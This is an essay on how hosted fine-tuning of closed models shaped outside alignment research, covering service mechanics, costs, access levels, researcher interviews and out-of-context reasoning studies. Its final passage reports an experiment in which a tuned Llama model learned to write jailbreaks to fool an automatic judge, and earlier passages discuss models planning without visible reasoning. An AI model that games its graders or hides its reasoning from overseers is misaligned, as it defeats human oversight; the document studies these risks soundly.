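# How hosted fine-tuning of closed models shaped alignment research outside the laboratories

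## What hosted fine-tuning lets an outside researcher do

Alignment research studies whether AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to make them do so. Much of it concerns large language models, programs that write text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. What a model predicts depends on its weights, the billions of numbers its developer set during training. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run, inspect and change these open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their strongest models. Outsiders use these closed models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the company's servers and get text back.

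Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies the data, the company trains its closed model on them, and the customer can then use the new version without having its weights. The companies intended the service for businesses that wanted a model to keep to a house style or a fixed output format. Researchers outside the laboratories could use it to train a model on a new behavior or a new set of facts and see what else about the model changed. From August 2023 they could do this with one of the models behind ChatGPT.

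Over the same years, researchers studying the internals of models (their weights and the intermediate numbers they compute) came to use open-weight models. The hosted service's features and price are the first things to consider in judging how far it pushed independent researchers toward experiments on behavior, and how far they would have turned to such experiments anyway.

### One job from start to finish

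Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model that learns to flatter people about one subject will flatter them about others. She writes a few thousand exchanges in which a user shows the assistant a short story and the assistant praises it, however bad it is. She also writes a control set in which the assistant judges the same stories candidly. Each exchange takes up one line of a text file. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, each example can be up to 65,536 tokens long for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and the service cuts off the end of any longer example.

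The researcher uploads the file and receives an identifier for it. The company then screens the data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, when the company opened GPT-3.5 Turbo for tuning in 2023, it passed training files through its moderation service and a second moderation system built on GPT-4 to catch examples that conflicted with its safety standards.

Next she creates the job, naming the model she wants to train, the file and the training method. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, the reference page for the service, lists three adjustable settings for a supervised job, the default kind. The number of epochs is the number of complete passes through the data. The batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update of its weights. The learning-rate multiplier scales the size of each update. OpenAI advises customers to leave all three on automatic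 at first, then add an epoch or two if the model copies the data too loosely, or remove one or two if it copies the data too rigidly. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers have also been able to fix the random seed since April 2024, which helps in repeating a run. She cannot choose the optimizer or train only some of the layers.

Training takes minutes or hours. The sample job in OpenAI's guide, which trained on ten short examples ten times each, finished about fifteen minutes after it was created. OpenAI then does another round of screening, testing the trained model's answers in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content and advice on illicit acts. If too many answers in a category fail, the company blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. None of the categories is for flattery, deception or faulty code. A researcher who wants to train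 those traits into a model probably has less trouble with the screening than one who wants a model that explains how to commit crimes, though both work at the provider's discretion.

If the model passes, the job returns a name that begins with "ft:". The researcher uses this name in her API requests in place of an ordinary model's name, and asks the model about business plans, a poem and a self-diagnosed rash. She then puts the same questions to the control model and to the model she started from, and compares the answers.

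OpenAI also saves a version of the model at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three, so she can see whether the flattery appeared early or late in training. She can start a new job from the tuned model, for instance to find out whether training it on candid answers removes the flattery. She never sees what the training changed inside the model.

### What the training does

In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to reproduce example answers. For a prompt x and a desired answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, training lowers the quantity

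L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the desired answer, having read everything before it. The sum is small if the model would have written that answer by itself. For each weight the training program works out which small change would lower L (the list of these directions is the gradient) and moves the weights accordingly. A customer can leave particular assistant messages out of the sum by marking them with a zero.

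The researcher's data specify what the model should do with short stories. This formula has no term for poems, rashes or anything else, so how the model responds to them is a by-product of the training. Most alignment experiments of this type measure that by-product.

OpenAI added preference tuning in December 2024, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no example answers. The model writes its own responses, a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* describes the grader as a programmable evaluation system and gives law and finance as typical uses. Alignment researchers can also use a flawed grader to study how a model learns to exploit it. OpenAI did not offer hosted reinforcement fine-tuning until May 2025, according to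 its *Fine-tuning updates*, a forum post with replies from the company's staff. It was offered for o4-mini, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, and only to organizations that had verified their identity. Graders had to run inside OpenAI's own system, and OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, is a way to do any of these kinds of training with less memory. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, and the computer has to hold several extra numbers in memory for each weight it may change. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Where a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, LoRA makes it multiply by W + BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains about 26.2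 million weights. With a rank of 32, meaning that B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, the addition contains 327,680 weights, or 1.25% as many. Researchers can store the adapter in a small file and switch it on and off.

OpenAI's public fine-tuning service has no setting for LoRA, a parameter-efficient method that people routinely use to tune open-weight models. A researcher using the service cannot vary the tuning method to see whether her result depends on it. OpenAI offered parameter-efficient methods to customers who worked directly with its technical staff, according to its *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*.

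### Changing a model without seeing into it

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts what a researcher can do with a language model into five kinds of access. Bucknall and Trager used the scheme to count papers and interview researchers, but it is also convenient for showing what hosted fine-tuning does not allow. The table applies it to OpenAI's service and to a model whose weights the researcher has downloaded.

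| Kind of access | What it covers | Hosted fine-tuning at OpenAI | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Sending prompts automatically, reading token probabilities, choosing the rule for picking the next token | Mostly: prompts, some settings, probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Supervised training, reinforcement learning, training on a loss function of one's own | Supervised and preference tuning; reinforcement tuning on o4-mini; no custom loss function | Yes |
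| Inspecting | Reading weights, activations, attention patterns and gradients | No | Yes |
| Modifying | Changing weights or activations directly, including while the model runs | No | Yes |
| Background information ("meta" in the original) | Training data, snapshots from training, families of related models, architecture | Little: several model sizes, and snapshots of the customer's own job | Only what the developer publishes |

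Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer. With downloaded weights, the researcher in the flattery example could record the activations while her model praises a bad story and while the control model criticizes it. She could train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to tell flattery from sincere praise. She could run an ablation, which means setting part of the model to zero, to check whether the flattery disappears. She could also copy the activations from one prompt's run into another's to see which component transfers the trait. Hosted services don't permit any of these methods, which are routine in interpretability, the branch of research that explains behavior from a model's internals.

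Hosted fine-tuning goes well beyond black-box access, which is access only to a model's inputs and outputs. A researcher who can only send prompts cannot change the model. One who can also train it can test causes experimentally, without seeing the model's internals, by changing the training data, holding the rest fixed and comparing the results. This can show which training data produce which behavior in that particular model, but not how the model produces it.

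The bottom row of the table favors open weights less than one might expect. Downloading a model gives a researcher its architecture but rarely its training data, and without that data she cannot rule out that a trait was partly present before fine-tuning. Comparing the model before and after tuning helps with both open and hosted models, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because earlier training may have made the trait easier to learn.

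Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a "research API" that offers at least supervised fine-tuning. They also recommended more detail about the tuning algorithm, access to token probabilities, families of related models, and model versions that stay available after newer ones come out. OpenAI's commercial service met the minimum and a few of the other recommendations. It was weakest on stability, because a tuned model lasts only as long as OpenAI keeps its base model running, and OpenAI has been closing the tuning service in stages since May 2026.

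### When the services opened

Outsiders could fine-tune closed OpenAI models well before 2023. In a forum post from about July 2021, *Fine-tuning Beta Release*, OpenAI opened fine-tuning of three of the smaller GPT-3 models to everyone with API access. At the time, it charged for using a tuned model but not for training it. *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* announced the service for all API customers on December 14, 2021.

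In 2023, hosted tuning expanded from GPT-3, which only continued a text, to a better model built for chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo opened for tuning on August 22, 2023, a date that OpenAI's *Deprecations* confirms. OpenAI claimed at the time that a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo could match the much stronger GPT-4 on some narrow tasks. So if a line of research began in late 2023, the arrival of a better model might explain the timing, but the existence of hosted tuning cannot, because GPT-3 could already be tuned.

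According to OpenAI, fine-tuning became available next for GPT-4o mini, on July 23, 2024, and then for GPT-4o, its flagship at the time, on August 20. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) announced that developers on every paid tier could tune both models, and that each organization would get a million free training tokens a day for GPT-4o until September 23. At the list price of $25 per million tokens, an organization that used the whole allowance for those five weeks got $875 worth of free training. That is a small sum for a laboratory or a bank, but enough to pay for several experiments by a student.

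OpenAI opened GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini to supervised fine-tuning on April 14, 2025, the day it released them, and added the still smaller GPT-4.1 nano on May 7. In *Announcing the GPT-4.1 model series for Azure AI Foundry developers*, Microsoft promised to offer fine-tuning of the first two on its cloud within the same week.

In 2024, Anthropic's smallest Claude 3 model, Haiku, became available for tuning on Amazon's Bedrock platform, and Google offered tuning of Gemini models on its own Vertex AI platform. The public had no comparable way to tune Anthropic's larger models. An outsider who wanted to train a company's best chat model rather than a smaller one therefore had good reason to use OpenAI in the second half of 2024.

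That advantage wore off. OpenAI's November 2026 price list has GPT-6.2 Astra at the top, but its fine-tuning section lists only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which were 19 months old by then.

### What an experiment costs

The training charge is the number of tokens in the file, times the number of epochs, times the price per token. In OpenAI's example from August 2023, training GPT-3.5 Turbo for three epochs on a file of 100,000 tokens, at $0.008 per thousand tokens, would cost $2.40.

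The flattery experiment is larger. If the file has 5,000 examples of 400 tokens each and the job runs for three epochs, it uses 6 million training tokens. On November 21, 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gave a training price of $25 per million tokens for GPT-4.1 and $5 for GPT-4.1 mini, so training costs $150 on the larger model and $30 on the smaller. The same job on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have cost $48 at the 2023 price.

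The researcher then has to pay to query the model. If she asks 50 questions 100 times each, with 100 tokens in each prompt and 200 in each answer, she uses half a million input tokens and a million output tokens. This adds $13.50 on a tuned GPT-4.1, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, and $3.60 on the mini version.

To run an experiment, she also needs the candid control set, and ideally a third set in which the assistant praises only the good stories. Training nine models, three on each set with different random seeds, would show how much the result varies by chance.

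The open-weight example uses a model with 32 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, it fills 64 gigabytes, which only just fits on a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory, so two are more comfortable. LoRA needs little additional memory. Full fine-tuning, at a typical 16 bytes per weight, would need 512 gigabytes and in practice a machine with eight such GPUs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ operations here. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in 48 minutes. Two GPUs for two hours leave ample time to load the model and collect its answers. The rent in the table, $3 per GPU-hour, is a round assumption, not a supplier's quote.

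| Route | One model | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, hosted | $163.50 | $1,471.50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, hosted | $33.60 | $302.40 |
| Open-weight model of 32 billion weights, LoRA, rented GPUs | $12 | $108 |

The assumed rent hardly matters for the comparison with GPT-4.1, because it would have to rise to about $41 per GPU-hour before the two routes cost the same. For GPT-4.1 mini, it would only have to rise to $8.40.

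Counting labor can make the hosted service cheaper overall. On the hosted service, the researcher writes a data file and a few lines of code. On rented machines, she also has to pick a training library, fit the model into memory, find out why a run crashed, save the adapter and set up a server that can produce 5,000 answers in reasonable time. If her time is worth $50 an hour, again an assumption, the hosted GPT-4.1 job is cheaper for a single model when renting would take more than three extra hours. For nine models, the threshold is about 27 extra hours with GPT-4.1 and just under four with GPT-4.1 mini.

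A newcomer could easily lose four hours, and possibly 27, to a first attempt, while a group that already has working scripts loses almost none. The hosted service therefore mainly helped people who were new to training models or wanted only a few runs, by saving them time. Anyone planning hundreds of runs had a financial reason to learn the alternative.

The comparison is valid only if the models are interchangeable, and for some questions they aren't. If a behavior appears only in a more capable model, researchers can't study it with a $12 run on a weaker one.

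### Three meanings of "shaped"

The statement that hosted fine-tuning shaped alignment research can cover three claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that access made a study possible. To support it, someone has to show that the experiment would have failed on every other model the researchers could have trained at the time. The best evidence is a direct comparison that uses the same data and questions on GPT-4o and on open-weight models from the same months, and finds the effect only in GPT-4o. A researcher's report of having dropped a project because no suitable model was open to tuning is also evidence, though weaker. If the experiment also works on an open-weight model from the same month, that comes close to refuting the claim. Success on a model from a year later does not, since nobody had that model when the study began.

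A weaker claim is that hosted access made one kind of study easier or cheaper than another. On this view, researchers could have used open weights but chose hosted fine-tuning because it was quicker or less trouble. Their own accounts would support this, particularly if they had the skill and hardware to use open weights. So would a burst of small experiments during the weeks in 2024 when fine-tuning was free, or a pattern of researchers trying ideas on hosted models first and moving the promising ones to open weights. Saving effort and money in this way can change how many studies get done and how early, without much changing the questions researchers ask.

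The most ambitious claim is that access drew people away from other work. A rising count of behavioral experiments does not establish this, because newcomers could account for the whole rise. The evidence has to concern people who had planned something else, such as an interpretability researcher who changes direction soon after a model opens for tuning, a mentor whose list of projects shifts, or someone who rewrites a proposal to fit the service. Even then, the researcher may have changed direction after coming to think that behavioral experiments teach more. Lack of access can certainly redirect people. Bucknall and Trager quote an academic whose lab had "settled on other projects" to avoid the limits on what it could do with closed models. That does not show whether gaining access has as strong an effect.

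The closing of OpenAI's service partly tests all three. If researchers continue the same experiments on open-weight models, the service was mostly a convenience by 2026, though it may have been indispensable in 2024. If some experiments stop, those experiments needed the service. If the researchers who ran them start studying model internals instead, the claim that the service had held them back from that work becomes much more plausible.

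## What researchers said and which models their papers used

Bucknall and Trager provide the closest thing to a baseline for judging whether hosted fine-tuning changed outside research, because their data predate the point when anyone could tune a good chat model. They collected their papers between April 3 and 7, 2023, and recorded what the companies' APIs offered on August 10, twelve days before OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo for tuning. On that date OpenAI's customers could tune only the base GPT-3 models. Google offered no tuning through its API, and Anthropic offered none as standard, though customers could register interest.

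### Sixty-six papers from before GPT-3.5 tuning

Bucknall and Trager started with papers published since 2020 by three large laboratories (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) and two smaller groups (Redwood Research and Conjecture). They discarded papers whose abstracts did not fit, which left 30, and then added 36 papers that cited the first batch. For each of the 66 papers, they recorded the research area and how the researchers had accessed the model. They counted access as internal if the researchers or their organization had built the model.

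| Area | Internal | API only | Open-source | Mixture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness (reliability under unusual or hostile inputs) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 66 |

No alignment paper used an API, and no interpretability paper relied on one alone. A third of the evaluation papers relied only on an API, and most evaluation at the time consisted of sending prompts and scoring the answers.

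The researchers' employers matter more than the totals for understanding outside research. Researchers at companies wrote 37 of the papers and used their own models in 26. Academics wrote 18, of which ten used only open-source models, five used only an API, two used a mixture and one used a model its authors had built. Academics in this sample were therefore already twice as likely to use only open-source models as only an API, some months before GPT-3.5 fine-tuning was available.

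Almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, which must mean 14 of the 19. Bucknall and Trager suggest that this need may explain why none of them used an API. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had been selling GPT-3 fine-tuning to all its API customers since 2021. Eleven of the papers used internal models, so their researchers had no need to rent someone else's. The other eight could have used the hosted service for some purposes, but it offered neither reinforcement learning nor custom loss functions, and alignment researchers were using both.

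In this coding, alignment meant work that makes a model more honest, more helpful or less toxic. The flattery experiment does the reverse, so it would probably have been coded as evaluation. The zero in the alignment row is therefore poor evidence about the kind of behavioral experiment that hosted tuning later supported.

If the availability of a tuning service had been enough to prompt many such experiments, I would expect a few by early 2023, but the alignment row has none. From this sample alone, I would guess that the quality of the tunable model mattered more than the availability of the service.

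 That reading is tentative, since a sample of this size could easily have missed a handful of papers.

The sampling limits what the counts can show. Starting from laboratory publications inflates the share of internal models and excludes outside papers that cited none of the first batch. The filter also removed papers that gave too little information about their models or were mainly about reinforcement-learning systems. Only one of the 66 papers came from independent researchers, who had built their own model. Bucknall and Trager believed that the sample captured the most significant directions in AI safety. They may be right, but the sample is less reliable for estimating how often researchers used each kind of model.

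### What twelve researchers said about choosing projects

Bucknall and Trager's interviews give more direct evidence of how researchers chose projects. Six of the twelve interviewees worked on alignment, four on evaluation and two on interpretability. Eight were primarily academics, two of them on sabbatical at companies, and the other four worked for companies. Seven of the eight academics said that access could decide whether a project went ahead, but none of the company employees did.

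One interviewee wanted to study how teaching a model something through fine-tuning changes its behavior, a general form of the flattery experiment. Without a practical way to tune a model, the researcher said, "I basically won't be able to do the project." Tuning the largest open-source models was too expensive and too complicated. This is the best single piece of testimony that hosted tuning of a capable model could make a study possible. But access did not prompt the researcher's interest in the subject, since the researcher already had the question and was looking for a tool. The statement is also conditional, and there is no record of whether the project went ahead.

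Another researcher had tried using feedback from a language model to help language models do better at certain tasks. The first results, with OpenAI's InstructGPT, were mediocre. A few weeks before the interview, OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a better model, to API customers, which led the team to begin thinking about the project again. The method worked only with models above a certain size, and even the largest open-source models were too small, so the researcher said the API was "our only choice, basically." The team needed only to prompt the model, not fine-tune it.

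The same person described a study that could not be run on the hosted service. The team wanted to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for giving answers people prefer, but OpenAI's API offered only supervised fine-tuning.

Lack of information also affected how researchers designed experiments. Two interviewees did not know what OpenAI's tuning did to a model, and both suspected that it changed only a small part of it. Acting on that suspicion, the researchers in one project assumed OpenAI was using soft prompt tuning, a light method that leaves most of the model fixed. They applied the same method to a second model so that the two would be roughly comparable. If OpenAI was in fact using a different method, the comparison was less fair than it appeared.

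An interpretability researcher wanted to explain how models handle variable binding, where a user says "let X denote sunflowers" and then refers to X. GPT-4 did this easily, but an open-source model with 20 billion parameters struggled, and the researcher wondered whether it was worth explaining the mechanism in a model that could barely do the task. A fine-tuning service would not have helped, because the project needed access to the internals of a better model.

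The testimony so far supports the view that access matters, but the interviews suggest that it did not draw researchers away from studying models' internals and toward studying their behavior. One researcher thought that cheap, extensive prompting could answer important safety questions, and that no interpretability agenda was far enough along to support confident claims about safety. Another said that evaluators would not know what to do with activations if they had them. A third had worked on interpretability and meant to continue, but expected most of the success to come from systems that explain themselves in conversation. This researcher compared interpretability to neuroscience, which they said had "barely made any progress in like 30 years" on how the brain works.

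These people would have had reasons to study behavior even with full access to the weights. One interviewee disagreed, and expected access to a model's internals to make research on deception much easier, because internals offer evidence independent of what the model writes. The others' doubts date from 2023, when interpretability researchers worked mostly with small models.

The interviews are limited as evidence about motives. They covered how people used models, what access research required and how that might change, so participants had reason to talk about access but little occasion to weigh it against a supervisor's interests or a grant. At least one question was leading. The interviewer asked whether the availability of models was restricting and limited the interviewee's agenda, and the interviewee replied, "Oh yeah, absolutely." Seven of eight academics agreed that access can decide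 a project, but nobody measured how often it does. None of the twelve participants worked independently, although independent researchers' views would be the most useful here.

### Counts since 2023

No later count appears to apply the same coding to safety papers. The closest is *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of papers published between 2019 and 2024. Its sample was not limited by field, but most of the papers were in computer science and AI.

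One study covered eight families of open models, including Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and drew on the most cited papers that mentioned each family in the title or abstract. Of roughly 550 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights (242 once duplicates are removed). About 67% of the 258 involved fine-tuning and 27% examined a model's internals.

For closed models, Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned GPT-4 or Claude 3. In 129 of these, the researchers had used one of the models, always by prompting and never by fine-tuning it. Miller and colleagues knew that some APIs allowed fine-tuning, so they searched for examples and found eight papers, all using OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

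The eight examples of hosted tuning found here don't show how many exist or that the practice was rare. The main search covered GPT-4 and Claude 3, but for most of the period the model that outsiders could tune was GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI opened GPT-4o for tuning only in August 2024, so researchers had four months to run an experiment, publish it and collect enough citations to rank. The search would also usually have missed a paper that tuned GPT-3.5 without mentioning it in the title or abstract.

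Miller and colleagues report that most of the researchers who tuned or examined open models could not have done the same work through a closed model's API. But Miller and colleagues had selected papers that needed access to model weights, which largely explains this result.

One of their reasons, OpenAI's 512-megabyte limit on training files, also matters little for alignment research. Some of the researchers used more data than that, but the flattery file is about 8 megabytes at four characters per token, so an alignment researcher could make it sixty times larger and still upload it. The lack of information about the tuning process is a more serious problem. Miller and colleagues think it limits the scientific validity of most work done through these services, and interviewees had made much the same complaint in 2023.

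A repeat of the 2023 count would have to separate papers whose authors tuned a model through an API from papers whose authors only prompted one. It would also have to include far more work by independent researchers. Until someone does this, there is no measured comparison of the field as a whole before and after hosted fine-tuning.

### Accounts after better models opened

Researchers' complaints seem to have changed by 2024. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) drew on interviews from March and April of that year and a review of six developers. By then, many developers' APIs allowed the prompting and fine-tuning that model evaluations require. Researchers still often lacked access to base models, families of related models and the filters that companies place around their models, and they had no deeper access to internals.

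Cost remained a barrier. Some developers subsidized API use for researchers, but Harrington and Vermeulen warn that companies can use such programs to favor work that suits their priorities or threatens them less commercially. Subsidies can therefore steer research regardless of a service's technical features. This is less of a concern when a tuning service is open to any paying customer and researchers can afford it.

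A forum exchange illustrates the choice between hosted and open models. A researcher had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on puzzles such as applying the same rearrangement of six items several times. A critic suggested that OpenAI's fine-tuning might be too weak for the results to mean much. The researcher replied that fine-tuning had worked considerably better than putting 50 examples in the prompt, with which the model reached about 60% accuracy on two applications and did poorly on three.

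The researcher then tried full fine-tuning on open models and gave up. A single A100, a GPU common in research, could barely handle a model with 1.4 billion weights, and the results were unimpressive. A model with 7 billion weights would have needed about 112 gigabytes of memory, and the larger version of the A100 has 80. LoRA would have fitted, but it would not have shown what full fine-tuning could do. So the researcher completed the hosted experiment but abandoned the check on open weights for lack of a few more GPUs. This supports the claim that the service made one kind of study easier, but it doesn't show that the researcher would have left the question alone without it.

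By mid-2026 some people outside the laboratories ranked limited access to fine-tuning low among their worries. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* lists five ways outsiders might fall behind laboratory employees, and puts the lack of fine-tuning and similar techniques last. Its author expects models that a laboratory has tuned for its own tasks to do well enough on other people's tasks. The post is about using AI to speed up research. One commenter replies that access to tuning and internals looks much more important for studying the models themselves, which the commenter considers about as important as using them to speed up research.

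Another commenter remembered OpenAI giving outsiders access to the base version of GPT-4, from before its chat training, more or less on request. By this account, most people didn't care because it was so much less useful than the finished model. This is one person's recollection, though a second commenter shared it. The commenter described access for using the model and did not mention tuning it.

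## Experiments on what models infer from their training data

Interviews and paper counts do not show what researchers would have done without hosted tuning. The work of Owain Evans, who leads the research group Truthful AI, and his collaborators helps show this, because they have run similar experiments on closed and open models since 2023. They study what a language model learns beyond the explicit content of its training data, and have done much of this work through OpenAI's tuning service.

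### Reasoning that never appears in the text

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as a model reaching a conclusion that requires real reasoning without that reasoning appearing in its context window, the text the model can draw on when it answers. His example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that first writes that Swift was born in 1989 and then names Camilo José Cela has reasoned in context. If it names Cela immediately, it has presumably combined the two facts internally. Evans admits that it is often unclear whether the model reasoned or just remembered the answer.

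Fine-tuning makes memorization easier to rule out, because the researcher can invent the facts. She picks a fact and tunes a model on thousands of short documents that each give a little evidence for it but never state it. She then asks the model about the fact, with none of the documents in the prompt, and doesn't let it write out any reasoning. She also has to check how often the model would have answered correctly without this tuning. The experiment requires only supervised tuning and a way to collect answers, both of which OpenAI sold.

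The safety question is whether people can supervise a model by reading what it writes. Evans (2023), in the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, argued that this depends on how capable models are of out-of-context reasoning. If the ability is strong and improves as models grow, a model could form plans that appear nowhere in its output, or work out dangerous information that its developers had removed from the training data. If the ability is weak and stays weak, a model has to write down its reasoning to reach new conclusions, so its overseers can read that reasoning and stop the model.

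### One function, from training data to answers

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) built five tasks on this design. In one, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 19 simple functions, such as x − 1, 3x and x + 14, and gave each a random six-letter name. If x − 1 is named qwyxbb, a training document is a few lines of Python code that import qwyxbb, apply it to −75 and print the result. The model learns to answer −76.

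A single training document in which the function turns −75 into −76 fits any number of functions, including x − 1 and −x − 151. Only many documents together single out x − 1, and none of them contains the definition. Each training step raises the probability the model gives to the correct output, such as −76, given the program, and nothing rewards the model for being able to write "x − 1".

The full training file had 96,000 documents, with inputs between −99 and 98, and the model went through it once. About half were of this plain kind, or around 13 for each pair of function and input. The rest trained the model to combine functions, but used only eight of the 19, and x − 1 was not among them.

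Treutlein, Choi and colleagues then asked the tuned model several kinds of question:

- To test whether it could define the function, they asked for a Python expression and ran the expression on a range of inputs. For x − 1 the models gave a correct definition about 65% of the time. For x + 5 they showed no sign of success, and often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3.
- To test inversion, they told the model that qwyxbb(n) = −76 and asked for a possible n. The right answer is −75. The models could do this for many functions, although training had only ever gone from input to output.
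- To test composition, they asked for the output of one function applied to the output of another. Applying x − 1 to 5 and then 3x to the result should give 12. On functions that the model had never seen combined, it beat the baseline by 6%. It did better, by 20%, when it had to add or subtract two functions' outputs.

A model might answer "x + 14" fairly often whatever the question, so for each function the researchers set a baseline by measuring how often the model gave that function's definition when they asked about one of the other names. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would score 1/19, or about 5%. The composition result is the weakest of the three, both because the margin is small and because it is the only test in the paper for which the training data included examples of the same type of question. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues found the task too hard for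 the model without those examples.

They also tried putting up to 200 training examples in the prompt of an untuned GPT-3.5, again with no written reasoning. On average this worked less well than tuning, which makes it less likely that the tuned model answers questions by recalling a few training examples and working out the function on the spot.

The other tasks used the same approach with different hidden facts. After training on distances between "City 50337" and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away, GPT-3.5 named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time and could often say what people eat there. In another task, the model saw single coin flips and had to infer each coin's bias. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time with 90% reliability, so the model had to combine evidence from many documents.

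According to *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, an interview for the podcast *The Inside View*, Evans informally asked alignment researchers beforehand whether the experiments would work, and for most of the results they said no. In a forum post about the paper, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues wrote that basically every task they tried worked once they adjusted the difficulty.

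One commenter on the post thought the results were unsurprising because the model already had an internal representation of "subtract 1" from its original training and could describe it in words or use it in a calculation. In this view, fine-tuning only connects the new name to the old idea, and the other abilities follow. Evans's group replied that the models predicted function values much more reliably than they stated the definition, so learning to predict the data does not automatically produce the other abilities.

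I think the commenter's account is still the most natural, and the reply mainly shows that the connection is often weak. To settle the question, someone would have to look for the representation of "subtract 1" inside the tuned model and see whether the name activates it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues suggested this kind of study, but nobody outside OpenAI could do it on GPT-3.5.

Because the service was closed, Treutlein and colleagues also could not determine why the tuned models learned too strong a bias in the coin task. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, the models put the probability above 90%. The cause might have been OpenAI's earlier chat training of the model or an undisclosed step in its tuning procedure.

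### Earlier experiments on GPT-3 and Llama

The group's first experiments of this kind came before *Connecting the Dots* and used weaker models. In his 2023 talk, Evans described one from that summer. The training data included a statement that a made-up company, Latent AI, makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and a separate statement that Pangolin answers in German. The researchers then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. They used ten such tasks and fine-tuned both GPT-3 and Meta's Llama.

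At first the model completely failed to use the facts it was fine-tuned on. It began to succeed when the training data included 300 GPT-4 rewrites of each fact. When it needed only one fact, because the prompt named the chatbot Pangolin directly, it did almost as well as when the fact was in the prompt. When it had to combine two facts, its performance fell sharply but stayed above chance.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models failed to make a much simpler inference. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", then asked who directed "A Journey Through Time". One set of facts put the name first and another put the description first. Each set had 900 documents, with 30 facts each worded 30 ways.

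| Order in the training data | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These figures are for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights. A model might have learned the reversed fact but not well enough to give it as an answer, so Berglund, Tong and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no detectable difference at any model size. Adding a third set of facts that appeared in both orders did not help, nor did enlarging the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 documents. However, when "A is B" is in the prompt, models easily conclude that B is A.

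Llama-1 with 7 billion weights failed in the same way. In another experiment, the researchers tuned only Llama-1 models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, on instructions to give a certain answer to a certain question. Accuracy on held-out pairs was above 80% when the instruction mentioned the question first and below 7% when it mentioned the answer first.

A third experiment tested GPT-4 without tuning it. The model could name a parent of 79% of the celebrities tested, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Only one of the paper's three experiments used OpenAI's tuning service, and that experiment gave the same result on a model the researchers could download.

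Research on causes and remedies needed more control over training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that on one reversal task Llama scored 0%, while GLM, which was trained with a different objective, scored about 80%. Changing the objective when tuning Llama raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not let users make this change.

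In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) also reduced the problem by training models on text in both directions, reversing each passage but keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. A customer could put reversed sentences in a fine-tuning file, but could not change how OpenAI had originally trained the model.

Another experiment from Evans's 2023 talk could not have used OpenAI's service. The group tuned Llama on statements that a model can get a high score from an automatic judge by writing a jailbreak, meaning text that tricks the judge. The training data contained no examples of jailbreaks. The researchers then asked the model for film reviews and told it that it would receive a score. The tuned model wrote a jailbreak 4% of the time, and the untuned model never did.

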